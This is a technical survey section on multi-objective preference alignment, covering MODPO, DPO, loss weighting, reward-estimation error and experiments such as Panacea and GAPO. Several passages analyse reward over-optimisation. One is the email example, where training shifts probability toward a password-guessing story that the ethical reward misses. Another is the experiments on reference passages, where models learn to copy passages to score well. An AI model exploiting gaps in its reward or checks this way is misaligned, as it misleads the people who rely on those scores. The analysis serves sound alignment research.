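A developer who has chosen the weights knows the formula for the best policy but still has to train a network to match it. Multi-objective RLHF does this with one reward model per goal and a round of reinforcement learning for each set of weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reinforcement learning for a single reward, and multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) does the same for a weighted sum of rewards. Under ideal conditions, MODPO provably reaches the same policy as multi-objective RLHF.

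### DPO in a few lines

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution for one reward and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Write D for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of one response minus that of the other. The model then becomes

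P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(βD).

The reward no longer appears, and a language model can compute all the remaining terms. DPO trains the policy directly on the recorded choices by minimising −log σ(βD), averaged over the comparisons, where D is now the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

Each comparison pushes D upwards with strength βσ(−βD), the magnitude of the loss's slope. This is close to β when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

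### The MODPO loss

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, apply the same idea to several rewards. They need preference data for at least one objective, k, and reward models for the others. The derivation has four steps:

1. Write the weighted reward in terms of its optimal policy: w·r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z.
2. Solve for the reward on objective k: r_k = (1/w_k) [β log(π/π_ref) − Σ_{j≠k} w_j r_j + β log Z].
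3. Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons on objective k. Both responses have the same Z, so it cancels again.
4. Replace the true rewards r_j with the reward models' estimates.

The loss for each comparison is then

−log σ( (β/w_k) D − m ), where m = (1/w_k) Σ_{j≠k} w_j [r_j(chosen) − r_j(rejected)].

This differs from the DPO loss in two ways. The factor β becomes β/w_k, and the loss subtracts a *margin* m, which measures how much better the chosen response is on the other objectives. If all the weight is on objective k, the margin is zero and the loss is the same as the DPO loss.

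A developer trains the margin reward models once and reuses them for every set of weights, but trains a separate policy for each set. The method adds two lines to the DPO code, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, training a model took less than a third of the GPU time of multi-objective RLHF.

### One pair, with and without the margin

In the email example, β is 1, the weight on helpfulness is 1 and the ethical weight is 2. People compare complying with redirecting and judge only which is more helpful. Complying has a helpfulness score of 2 and redirecting has a score of 1, so people pick complying 73% of the time. The ethical reward is −1 for complying and 0 for redirecting.

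When a labeler picks complying, the margin is 2 × (−1 − 0) = −2. When a labeler picks redirecting, it is 2. Before training, the policy equals the reference model and D is zero, so the comparisons exert these forces:

| | Force when complying wins (73%) | Force when redirecting wins (27%) | Average push towards complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| MODPO, ethical weight 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.15 |

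Both rows use the same labels, but the margin reverses the direction of training. The majority of labels, which favour complying, have almost no effect in MODPO because the ethical reward counts more strongly against it.

The forces balance when the log-ratio for complying is 1 lower than the log-ratio for redirecting. The reference model complies 5/3 times as often as it redirects, so the trained model complies (5/3)/e = 0.613 times as often as it redirects. The exact solution complies 33.0% of the time and redirects 53.8% of the time, which gives the same ratio.

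### What the proof establishes

The proof that MODPO loses nothing is Zhou and colleagues' Proposition 1. It concerns classes of rewards, where two rewards belong to the same class if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. According to the proposition, for any function g(x, y), every class contains a reward of the form

β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − g(x, y)

for some policy π. To prove it, take any reward r and let π be the optimal policy for r + g. Then r equals the expression above plus β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Replacing β with β/w_k, and g with the weighted sum of the other rewards divided by w_k, gives the form that MODPO uses.

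So some policy exactly represents people's true reward on objective k, whatever that reward is. Zhou and colleagues say that their appendix shows the loss "guarantees the optimal language model", but the proposition doesn't involve the loss. Proving this requires one more step, which is standard. With unlimited data, the average loss is lowest when the predicted preference rate for every pair equals the true rate. The multi-objective RLHF optimum matches the true rate on every pair. It is the only policy that does so if the comparisons connect all the responses to each prompt, directly or through other responses, because the comparisons then fix the ratio between any two responses' probabilities, and the probabilities must sum to 1.

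The ideal minimiser of the MODPO loss is therefore the exponential tilt for the weights w. This result does not bound how close a network gets to that minimiser with a given amount of data or training.

### What the equivalence needs

Coverage is the condition that matters most for forbidden behaviour. Suppose the email data compares complying only with redirecting. The loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 0.613 but doesn't constrain the probability of refusing, so a policy that refuses 13% of the time can have the same loss as one that refuses 99% of the time. If the data instead left out complying, the loss would not limit how often the model breaks the rule. RLHF handles missing comparisons differently because it scores the policy's own responses and applies the KL penalty to all of them. However, the reward model may score responses inaccurately when they are unlike those in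 its data.

Labelers must also choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and judge only objective k. If they chose at random between complying and redirecting a fifth of the time, complying would win 68% of comparisons instead of 73%. MODPO would then fit a helpfulness gap of 0.78 instead of 1, which has the same effect as cutting the weight on helpfulness by about a fifth for this pair.

The margin rewards must have the correct scale, but their zero points don't matter because only differences enter the loss. Scale matters because the preference data fixes the units of r_k, while a reward from another source has its own units. For example, Zhou and colleagues' experiments on answering questions from reference passages used a factual accuracy reward model that gives each part of a sentence 1 if it has no error and −1 if it has one. Giving that score and human preference equal weights doesn't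 make them equally important.

The network must be able to represent the optimal policy, and training must find it. It is also necessary that w_k be above zero and that the reference model give every response a positive probability, which Rafailov and colleagues assume explicitly in the corresponding theorem for DPO.

### When the weight on the preference data is small

The loss divides by w_k, so it is undefined when w_k is zero. As w_k approaches zero, the ideal minimiser approaches the optimal policy for the other rewards alone, but the training updates become very uneven. In the email example with β = 1 and weights of 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on ethics, a label that favours complying has a margin of −9 and an initial force of 0.001, while a label that favours redirecting has a force of almost 10. The average push is in the right direction, but it comes entirely from the 27% of labels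 that favour redirecting. If each prompt had only one label, most prompts would have almost no effect on the model.

With preference data for two objectives, a developer can avoid this by using the data for whichever objective has the larger weight, so that w_k is never below one half. Zhou and colleagues tried both choices of k for helpfulness and harmlessness, and neither was consistently better. They trained their harmlessness reward with DPO, so it was itself a language model, and they used it as the policy for a helpfulness weight of zero.

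Another solution needs no human preferences at the last stage. It puts every reward into the margin, labels each pair by tossing a coin, and gives this dummy objective a weight of 1. The policy fits coin tosses best when it predicts 50% for every pair, which requires βD = m. The log-ratios then match the weighted rewards exactly, even if some weights are zero. Zhou and colleagues used this method to combine three rewards when none of them came from pairwise preferences.

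### Shortcuts that lead to a different policy

*Loss weighting* is simpler than MODPO. It trains on the ordinary DPO loss for each objective, multiplied by that objective's weight, and needs no reward models. Suppose the weights sum to 1 and people judge the same pairs on every objective. If people prefer the first response at rate P_i on objective i, the loss is lowest when

σ(βD) = Σ_i w_i P_i,

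whereas MODPO's optimum has βD equal to the weighted sum of the reward gaps. Loss weighting therefore averages preference rates instead of rewards. A rate cannot exceed 1, so a very severe harm counts hardly more than an obvious one.

For example, suppose response A beats B by 6 on harmlessness, while B beats A by 2 on helpfulness, and the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted reward is higher for A by 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4. But people prefer A 99.8% of the time on harmlessness and 11.9% on helpfulness, and the weighted average of these rates is 38.3%, which favours B. If the harmlessness gap were 600 instead of 6, the average would still be 38.3%.

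For this pair, loss weighting acts like MODPO with a harmlessness weight of 0.19 instead of 0.3. The discrepancy varies from pair to pair, so the resulting policy generally isn't the exponential tilt for any single set of weights. When it isn't, it is not Pareto-optimal for the penalised values. Loss weighting also limits the effect of a large ethical weight. As w_e grows, the policy approaches the model trained on the ethical reward alone, which complies 27% of the time in the email example with β = 1. MODPO with an ethical weight of 10 complies 0.017% of the time.

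Running ordinary DPO on the combined datasets is equivalent to weighting the objectives' losses, with each objective's share of the pairs as its weight. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, used such a mixture as a baseline, with 6,000 pairs judged on helpfulness and 6,000 from another dataset judged on verbosity. When the prompts differ between the datasets, a flexible enough model can learn to be helpful on one set of prompts and to follow the verbosity preferences on the other, without learning a trade-off between the two objectives.

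Some developers instead keep only the pairs on which the objectives agree. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this on a toy problem and found that it missed much of the Pareto front. In theory, it leads to a single point, which the developer cannot choose. If the labels for two objectives are independent draws from Bradley-Terry models, the odds that both favour the first response, given that they agree, are exp(Δr₁ + Δr₂), where Δ is the reward gap. DPO on the remaining pairs therefore has the same optimum as a weight of 1 on each objective.

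Ordinary DPO matches MODPO if every label reflects the weighted reward, for instance when labelers apply the weights themselves. Agnihotri and colleagues also report missing much of the front with such labels. But they compare with a rule that picks the single best response under a constraint and has no KL penalty, so their result doesn't contradict the equivalence.

*Parameter averaging* applies the rewarded-soups method to DPO models. Like rewarded soups, it fails because a network's outputs are not linear in its parameters. Erdogan avoids this problem by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the starting parameters. A weighted sum of parameter changes then produces exactly the same weighted sum of logit changes. When the weights sum to 1, this gives the token-by-token mixture used in multi-objective decoding, which still differs from the optimal distribution over whole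 responses.

### Which guarantees carry over

When all its conditions hold, MODPO's policy has the properties of the exponential tilt. With non-negative weights that sum to 1, it is Pareto-optimal for the average rewards, each minus the KL penalty. It also has the same support as the reference model, so no finite weight on the ethical reward can rule out a response that the reference model sometimes gives.

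A developer could try to get closer to a ban by using harmlessness as objective k, with labelers who always prefer the safe response. No finite reward gap produces a preference rate of 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the probability of the harmful response approaches zero, though it never reaches zero. The KL penalty no longer stops this decline. The loss directly lowers the probability only of harmful responses in the data.

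### One policy for every set of weights

Panacea trains a single network on random weights instead of a separate policy for each set of weights, and one could do the same with the MODPO loss. A flexible enough network could minimise the loss for each set of weights separately, so the equivalence would hold for almost all of them. However, the loss divides by w_k, so if w_k were uniform between 0 and 1, the average gradient from some pairs would be infinite. Multiplying each loss by w_k fixes this without changing the optimum for any set of weights.

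Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, train a single policy with the objective weights in its prompt, using responses sampled during training. Such a method keeps the equivalence if it draws each winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability for the weighted reward, because the ideal policy for each set of weights is then the same as MODPO's. If the response with the higher weighted reward always wins, the labels are one-sided and the loss again has no finite optimum. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that Gupta and colleagues had to tune the distribution of objective weights for each task to keep the policy from collapsing.

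*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) also feeds random weights to one network, but it averages weighted DPO losses. It cites MODPO for this approach, although weighting the losses gives a different optimum from MODPO's. A developer can change the strength of the KL penalty after training by moving the model's scores towards or away from the base model's. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) extends DPO from pairs to lists of responses. Its target is a weighted average of the objectives' preference distributions, so it too combines probabilities instead of rewards.

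*Which Preferences to Train On?* returns to reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in the prompt. During training, an adversary shifts the distribution of weights towards those on which the policy scores worst. Its proposition is that the policy is approximately Pareto-optimal at positive weights if one network can come within a small error of the best policy for every set of weights. This is MODPO's flexibility assumption applied to all the weights at once. The objective as written omits the KL penalty, so its ideal policy would not be the exponential tilt.

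Other recent methods produce a single policy without requiring the user to specify a trade-off. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, compute a DPO gradient for each objective and combine the gradients with a rule designed for conflicting goals. To reduce labelling, they request a judgement on a given pair and objective only where they expect it to change the policy most. *MGDA-Decoupled* looks for an update direction that improves every objective's DPO loss at once. Both methods avoid MODPO's reward models but do not aim at the optimum for a chosen weighted reward. Training that seeks shared improvements can stop at any policy where none remain, so the compromise it reaches may depend on where it started and the path it took.

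## What is lost when the rewards are estimated from data

The exact solution assumes the rewards are known, but a developer only has estimates of them. Because the rewards appear in an exponent, small errors in the estimates can have large effects, and a large ethical weight amplifies the effect of errors in the ethical reward.

### From reward errors to policy errors

Let R be the true weighted reward and R̂ the learned one, and suppose they never differ by more than ε on any response to a prompt. The ideal policy π* and the learned policy π̂ tilt the same reference model, so

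log [π̂(y) / π*(y)] = [R̂(y) − R(y)] / β − log(Ẑ / Z).

The first term on the right lies between −ε/β and ε/β. Every term in the sum Ẑ is within a factor of exp(ε/β) of the matching term in Z, so log(Ẑ/Z) lies in the same range. So no log-probability can change by more than 2ε/β. The change comes close to this limit when the learned reward is ε too high for one rare response and ε too low for all the others.

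If the helpfulness reward is off by at most ε₁ and the ethical reward by at most ε₂, ε can be as large as ε₁ + w_e ε₂. Suppose β is 1, helpfulness is exact and the ethical reward is off by up to 0.1. With an ethical weight of 2, a probability can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5. With a weight of 15.1, which was required to get a violation rate of one in a million on the email prompt, the factor can reach 20.

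### A violation that the ethical model misses

In the email example, the reference model complies half the time. Suppose that a tenth of these answers wrap the instructions for guessing the password in a short story, and that the learned ethical reward gives the story 0 instead of −1. Compliance then splits into a detected part with a reference probability of 0.45 and a missed part with 0.05. With β = 1, the exact solution gives these probabilities:

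| Ethical weight | Detected violations | Missed violations | All violations | All violations with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.706 | 0.078 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.201 | 0.447 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.00011 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.00017 |

As the ethical weight grows without limit, the probability of the missed violation rises from 7.8% toward 26.7%. The weight lowers the probability of the detected violations, and normalisation shares what they lose among all the other responses, including the story, in proportion to their probabilities. With a perfect detector, the log-odds of a violation would keep falling by w_e/β as the weight grew. Here, the odds of the missed violation against the permitted responses stay at 0.36 at any weight. For the total violation rate to fall to one in a million, the ethical model could miss at most one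 in 3.6 million of the helpful model's violations.

Setting a floor instead of a weight doesn't help if the same learned reward measures compliance with the floor. Limiting violations to 10% of answers leads to an ethical weight of 3.07, and detected violations do make up 10% of the answers, but the story, a violation the learned reward misses, makes up another 24%.

The detector in this example correctly classifies 95% of the reference model's answers. With a large ethical weight, it correctly classifies only 73% of the trained model's answers, because training has shifted probability towards answers that the detector misclassifies.

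Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured a related loss of reward model accuracy. They paired responses that a model produced during RLHF with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. They then checked whether the reward model ranked each pair the same way as a stronger "gold" model, which stood in for human judges. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the RLHF response contained only tokens that were plausible continuations under the reward model's training data, but on only 58.1% when it contained other tokens. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Responses containing these other tokens became more common as training went on.

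Dai and colleagues point out that the KL penalty doesn't account for where the reward model is reliable. The penalty for a given change in probabilities is the same whether the reward model was trained on many similar responses or none. Their method instead assigns the lowest possible value to any token outside the reward model's training distribution, which in theory drives the probability of such tokens to zero. This addresses unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors on familiar ones, and the reward model was still wrong on about a quarter of the familiar pairs.

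### The units of a learned reward

Preference data give reward differences in units of label noise, so the size of a gap depends on how consistently people judge it as well as on how much it matters. Suppose labelers agree 95% of the time about which of two answers is shorter, but only 73% of the time about which is less harmful. The learned gaps are 2.9 for brevity and 1 for harmlessness. With equal weights, this difference in length counts almost three times as much as this difference in harm, even though nobody chose that ratio.

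Large gaps are also hard to measure. Estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 comparisons of the two responses. Estimating a gap of 6 with the same precision takes about 1,600, because people pick the better response 99.75% of the time. With fewer comparisons, the labels may well be unanimous, and then a serious harm looks the same as a catastrophic one.

Comparing responses on each objective separately doesn't show how people would trade one objective against another. To learn this, Xiong and Singh also ask people which objective two responses differ on most. They assume that the chance of naming objective i is proportional to exp(α_i × |gap on objective i|), where α_i is the objective's importance weight, and estimate the weights from the answers. If the learned reward for an objective has an inflated scale, a smaller α_i can compensate. But people may name the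 difference that is easiest to notice instead of the one that matters most, and the estimated weights would then measure how noticeable the differences are.

### Letting labelers report a conflict

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* studies a different kind of label. A labeler compares two sequences of actions (in the simplest case, two responses to a prompt) and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because the objectives conflict. Nobody labels the objectives separately, so the learner has to infer them from these answers.

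With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's advantage on each. Each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equally good: a
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + b

Here a and b are the labeler's general tendencies to give the last two answers, and γ is their sensitivity to conflict. When a = 0.5, b = 0 and γ = 0.5, the labeler prefers the first option 88% of the time if it is better by 3 on both objectives, and calls the pair incomparable 70% of the time if the first option is better by 3 on one objective and worse by 3 on the other.

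Even unlimited data of this kind determine only some of the scales. They fix the sum of the objectives, because the sum alone decides how often the labeler prefers one option to the other. The differences between the objectives are fixed only up to an unknown factor c, since a labeler who is twice as sensitive to conflicts half as large gives the same answers. With two objectives, the data also don't show which is which, and with three or more, infinitely many rotations of the objectives fit equally well. These results assume that the utilities are linear in known features and that the comparisons are varied enough, which with k features requires at least k(k+1)/2 distinct differences between options.

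Equal weights on the learned objectives therefore always give the best policy for the labeler's overall judgement. Other weights give a different trade-off from the one requested. If c is 0.5, a developer who asks for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the policy for true weights of 0.7 and 0.3. With the same c, varying a learned weight from 0 to 1 varies the true weight only from 0.25 to 0.75.

The paper's guarantees about the Pareto front depend on the number of objectives:

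- With two objectives, every policy that maximises a weighted sum of the learned objectives also maximises a weighted sum of the true ones, provided c is at most 1. The developer can ensure this by assuming a high enough value for γ.
- With three, the policy is Pareto-optimal if the weights are close enough to equal. Otherwise the theorem limits how far any other policy can beat it on all three objectives at once. At worst, this limit is a quarter of the largest range of any objective.
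- With more than three, the paper describes the guarantees as vacuous.

With three objectives, a rotation can turn a positive weight into a negative one. Suppose c is 1 and the developer puts all the weight on the first learned objective. One possible rotation turns this into weights of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 on the true objectives. If harmlessness gets the negative weight, the developer is rewarding harm.

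These theorems are about average utility without a KL penalty, but the two-objective result also holds for the penalised front. A weighted sum of the learned objectives equals some weighted sum of the true ones with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so both sums give the same exponential tilt.

As the number of labels N grows, the best-fitting model's predictions approach the labeler's true answer probabilities, with an error bound that shrinks as 1/√N. Finding the best fit is harder than in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards, where any local optimum is the global one. The paper proves that the loss is non-convex for any model of the four answers that behaves sensibly in extreme cases, so training can stop at a local optimum that isn't global. The paper's error bound for a local optimum has an extra term that is proportional to how often labelers answer "incomparable"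 and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, the paper gives a procedure that finds the global optimum.

### How many samples a good policy needs

Most work on sample sizes in the KL-regularized bandit deals with a single reward. It measures a learned policy π̂ by its gap g, which is how far its penalised value falls below the best possible. This gap equals β KL(π̂ ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal policy. If π̂ is the exact solution for an estimated reward that is off by at most ε, the gap is at most ε²/(2β).

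Learning is faster with the penalty than without it because this bound is quadratic in the error. The error in an estimated reward usually shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, so the gap shrinks as 1/n. Without the penalty, the best policy always picks the top-scoring response, so a small error can make it pick a response whose true reward is up to 2ε below the best, and the gap shrinks only as 1/√n.

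Earlier analyses of RLHF required on the order of 1/g² samples, the same as without a KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues prove that about 1/(βg) samples are enough when g is small, and that no algorithm can do better in general. With β = 0.1 and g = 0.001, this is 10,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring constants and a term for the complexity of the reward.

Their algorithm has two stages. The first draws responses from the reference model, collects feedback on them, and fits a reward. The second draws responses from the exponential tilt for that reward, collects feedback on those, and refits the reward to all the data. In the email example, the second stage would help with the missed violation if the labelers recognised it, because the story makes up about 27% of the tilted policy's answers at a high ethical weight, compared with 5% of the reference model's.

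The first stage depends on *coverage*, which is how well the reference model's responses reveal errors in the reward. Zhao and colleagues measure it by D², the largest possible squared error on any single response divided by the average squared error on the reference model's responses. The first stage needs about D²/β² samples, regardless of the target gap. Suppose a harmful response makes up one in 100,000 of the reference model's answers across all prompts, and no other response gives any information about its reward. D² is then about 100,000, and with β = 0.1 the first stage needs on the order of ten million samples. Under a different coverage condition, based on how much more likely a response can become within a limited KL divergence, the coverage coefficient multiplies the 1/(βg) term instead of adding a separate term.

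When the feedback consists of preferences, the bounds also contain a factor of e^B, where B is the range of the reward. The factor appears because large reward gaps are hard to measure from nearly unanimous choices. Zhao and colleagues note that a developer can limit B by clipping the reward model's scores, but that DPO has no separate reward model to clip.

Wu and colleagues prove that a simpler approach, *greedy sampling*, also achieves the 1/g rate on a fixed dataset. It fits the reward and uses the resulting tilt directly, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. When the model keeps collecting data as it learns, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, compared with √T for ordinary bandits. Greedy sampling works because the optimal policy keeps every response's probability within a bounded factor of its reference probability, so the learner never stops trying any response.

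The rates omit large constants. For a fixed dataset of preferences and rewards between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues' bound is proportional to (6/β) exp(2/β + 1)/g. The factor in front of 1/g is about 120 at β = 1 and about 80 billion at β = 0.1. In their simulations, which used β = 1 and six possible actions, greedy sampling had an only slightly larger total shortfall than methods that add a bonus for uncertainty.

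Three papers refine the results for a single reward. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that the shortfall of greedy sampling grows only polylogarithmically. Its bound does not involve the eluder dimension, a measure of the reward class's complexity that appears in Wu and colleagues' result. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a nearly sharp analysis of the simplest case, which has no prompts. For fixed datasets, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) constructs hard problems in which the share of samples that helps to compare two given responses is inversely proportional to the coverage coefficient, so poor coverage multiplies the amount of data needed.

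### Several learned rewards

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues consider a vector of rewards, but for fixed weights the quadratic bound still applies to the weighted sum. If only the ethical reward has an error, of at most ε₂, the gap is at most (w_e ε₂)²/(2β). If the ethical weight is raised tenfold, ε₂ must be ten times smaller to keep the same bound, which takes about a hundred times as many ethical comparisons.

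Xiong and Singh's theorem covers several rewards, but its bound shrinks more slowly, at a rate of 1/√M for M comparisons per goal, and depends on the goal with the worst coverage. A goal has good coverage when its compared responses differ in every direction of the feature space. If the harmlessness data never include pairs that differ in some relevant feature, more comparisons on helpfulness won't make up for it.

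A small gap also gives an approximate form of Pareto optimality. Suppose a policy's weighted sum of objectives is within g of the maximum, where the weights are positive and sum to 1 and the KL penalty is subtracted from each objective. Then no other policy can beat it by more than g on every objective, because that policy's weighted sum would exceed the maximum. But another policy could beat it by as much as g/w_j on objective j, which has weight w_j, and match it on the rest. If harmlessness has a weight of 0.01 and the gap is 0.02, another policy could score 2 higher on harmlessness and no lower on any other objective.

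All of these guarantees assume that the reward behind the labels is the true one and that the learner's set of candidate rewards includes it. If the labelers see nothing wrong with the story about the password, the reward behind their labels gives it 0. More comparisons then bring the policy closer to the optimal policy for that reward, which produces the story 26.7% of the time at an ethical weight of 10.

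## Fine-tuning experiments that trace trade-off fronts

To trace a front, researchers train a language model at several sets of weights, measure each model's average score on every goal, and plot the results. Some have found that other methods reach points further out than linear weighting does. These results are consistent with the theorem that linear weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy, because the theorem is about exact optima and a training run only approximates one.

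### What a plotted front can show

A model trained with weights w should have a higher w-weighted sum of penalised values than any other policy. If another model beats it on every goal after subtracting each model's own KL penalty, its training fell short. Comparing models trained by the same method with different weights can often reveal this. For example, if a model trained with a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness scores 3.0 on its own weighted sum, and a model trained with a weight of 0.6 scores 3.2 on that same sum, the first run missed its optimum.

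No plot can show that a method reached the whole front, because plots compare a model only with other models that someone has trained. A model's shortfall from the front is measurable in principle, since it equals β log Z, averaged over prompts, minus the model's penalised value. But a limited sample from the reference model usually misses the rare responses with very high scores, so an estimate of log Z from that sample is too low on average. It can reveal a shortfall but can't rule one out.

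Most plots show average rewards without the penalty, and these are harder to interpret. In the vaccine example with β = 0.1, the exact solutions for brevity weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 have these values:

| Weight on brevity | Average rewards | Penalised values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998, 0.001 | 0.890, −0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.484, 0.484 | 0.476, 0.476 |
| 0 | 0.001, 0.998 | −0.107, 0.890 |

The straight line between the two extreme policies' average rewards passes through about (0.5, 0.5), so the middle policy lies below it. A plot of rewards alone can therefore bend inwards even if every model is exactly optimal. For penalised values, the line passes through (0.392, 0.392) and the middle policy lies above it, as the theorem requires.

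Plots with few points can also mislead. If one method produces only the two extreme policies and another produces only the middle one, the second method appears to beat the line drawn between the first method's points, even though both have found exact solutions.

### MODPO against multi-objective RLHF

MODPO and multi-objective RLHF have the same ideal policy, so any gap between their fronts must come from imperfect training or imperfect rewards. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods in 2023 on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and trained it with objective weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, using β values of 0.1 and 0.5.

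In one version of the experiment, two existing reward models relabelled the data and later scored the results. Both methods learned from the labels, never directly from the reward models' scores. MODPO's fronts were at least as good as those of multi-objective RLHF at both values of β. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness and multi-objective RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is a harmless response that reinforcement learning easily finds.

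Zhou and colleagues also plotted each reward against the KL divergence, which few other studies do. At β = 0.1 the two methods got about the same reward for the same divergence. At β = 0.5 MODPO's lead was larger, but its models had also moved a little further from the reference model, so the plot of rewards alone overstates that lead.

A second version used the original human labels, with β set to 0.1. GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, both relative to the starting model. MODPO again produced the better front and took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for multi-objective RLHF.

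For these plots, Zhou and colleagues tested each model every tenth of an epoch and kept only the results on a front. Choosing checkpoints after testing makes a front look better than a typical run and favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

In further experiments on answering questions from reference passages, MODPO outperformed the other methods at similar divergences. The same reward models guided training and judged the answers. Some models with a high weight on factual accuracy or completeness learned to copy passages from the source, which scores well on both rewards but isn't what most readers want.

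### Panacea and the limits of hypervolume

Zhong and colleagues tested in 2024 whether Panacea's single model could cover a whole front. Their main baseline was rewarded soups, the parameter-averaging method. They measured hypervolume, the volume that a method's policies dominate above a fixed reference point. They also measured *spacing*, the standard deviation of each policy's distance to its nearest neighbour, for which lower is supposed to be better. These are some of their results, with the goals in the last three rows being styles of writing, such as humorous or philosophical:

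| Goals and starting model | Training | Hypervolume, soups | Hypervolume, Panacea | Spacing, soups | Spacing, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless (Llama-1) | RLHF | 517 | 915 | 330 | 207 |
| Helpful, harmless (Llama-2) | RLHF | 519 | 840 | 90 | 276 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise (Llama-2) | RLHF | 13,519 | 17,097 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| 3 styles (Llama-3) | Supervised | 0.29 | 0.50 | 6.37 | 2.13 |
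| 5 styles (Llama-3) | Supervised | 0.08 | 0.33 | 4.91 | 2.28 |
| 10 styles (Llama-3) | Supervised | 0.01 | 0.12 | 3.94 | 2.19 |

Panacea has the larger hypervolume in every row, but the size of its lead is hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues call the ten-style result an order-of-magnitude improvement. If Panacea's dominated region had the same shape as the baseline's but were s times as long in every direction, the ratio of hypervolumes would be s to the power of the number of goals. With ten goals, a ratio of 12 requires an s of only 1.28. The ratios for three and five goals give s values of 1.20 and 1.33, so by this measure the lead hardly grows with the number of goals.

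Changing the reference point can reverse how hypervolume ranks two methods. Suppose one method produces policies with values (3, 1) and (1, 3), and another produces a single policy with values (2, 2). With reference point (0, 0), the first method's hypervolume is 5 and the second's is 4. With reference point (1, 1), they are 0 and 1. Hypervolume also depends on the units of the rewards, and adding policies can never reduce it.

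Spacing has a different weakness, which is that a method that produces nearly identical policies gets an excellent score. With three goals under RLHF, most of the rewarded-soups models clustered in one corner of the plot, yet their spacing was slightly better than Panacea's.

The experiments with up to ten goals also test imitation rather than RLHF. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-3 to answer prompts in each style and trained Panacea to imitate the answers. If p_i is the distribution of answers in style i, the policy that maximises the weighted imitation objective is Σ_i w_i p_i. With equal weights on humour and philosophy, the ideal model gives a humorous answer half the time and a philosophical one the other half. Under RLHF, the ideal model is instead found by multiplying the single-reward models' probabilities, which favours answers that are likely under both models.

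On Llama-1, Zhong and colleagues also trained 11 separate RLHF models, one for each set of reward weights. Researchers commonly treat the front from such separate models as an upper bound, but Panacea's single model had a better one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one trade-off helped it learn the others. The plots show only rewards, so Panacea may have scored higher by moving further from the reference model. If its lead remains after the KL penalty is subtracted, the separate models had not reached their optima.

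For the same reason, the convex fronts they report don't test their theorem directly. The theorem predicts convexity for penalised values, and in the vaccine example the exact optima have a reward front that curves the other way.

The DPO experiments measured how often the model ranked pairs of responses in the same order as people. Panacea's lead nearly disappeared on Llama-1, with a hypervolume of 0.322 against 0.319. Linear weights did slightly better than Tchebycheff scalarization on both starting models, so these tests provide no evidence that linear weighting missed part of the front.

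### GAPO: rescaling the gradients

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), argue that conflicting goals make weighted rewards hard to optimise. They instead combine the goals' *gradients*, the directions in parameter space that raise each goal's score fastest. An older method, multiple-gradient descent (MGDA), moves along the shortest weighted average of the gradients. This normally improves all goals equally fast, and it stops when no direction improves every goal. But the goal with the smallest gradient influences the average most, even if it has little left to gain. GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length before averaging, or by its squared length in a second version.

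With two goals, the first version of GAPO always gives the two rescaled gradients equal weight, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length lies halfway between them. This is linear weighting in which each goal's weight is inversely proportional to the current length of its gradient.

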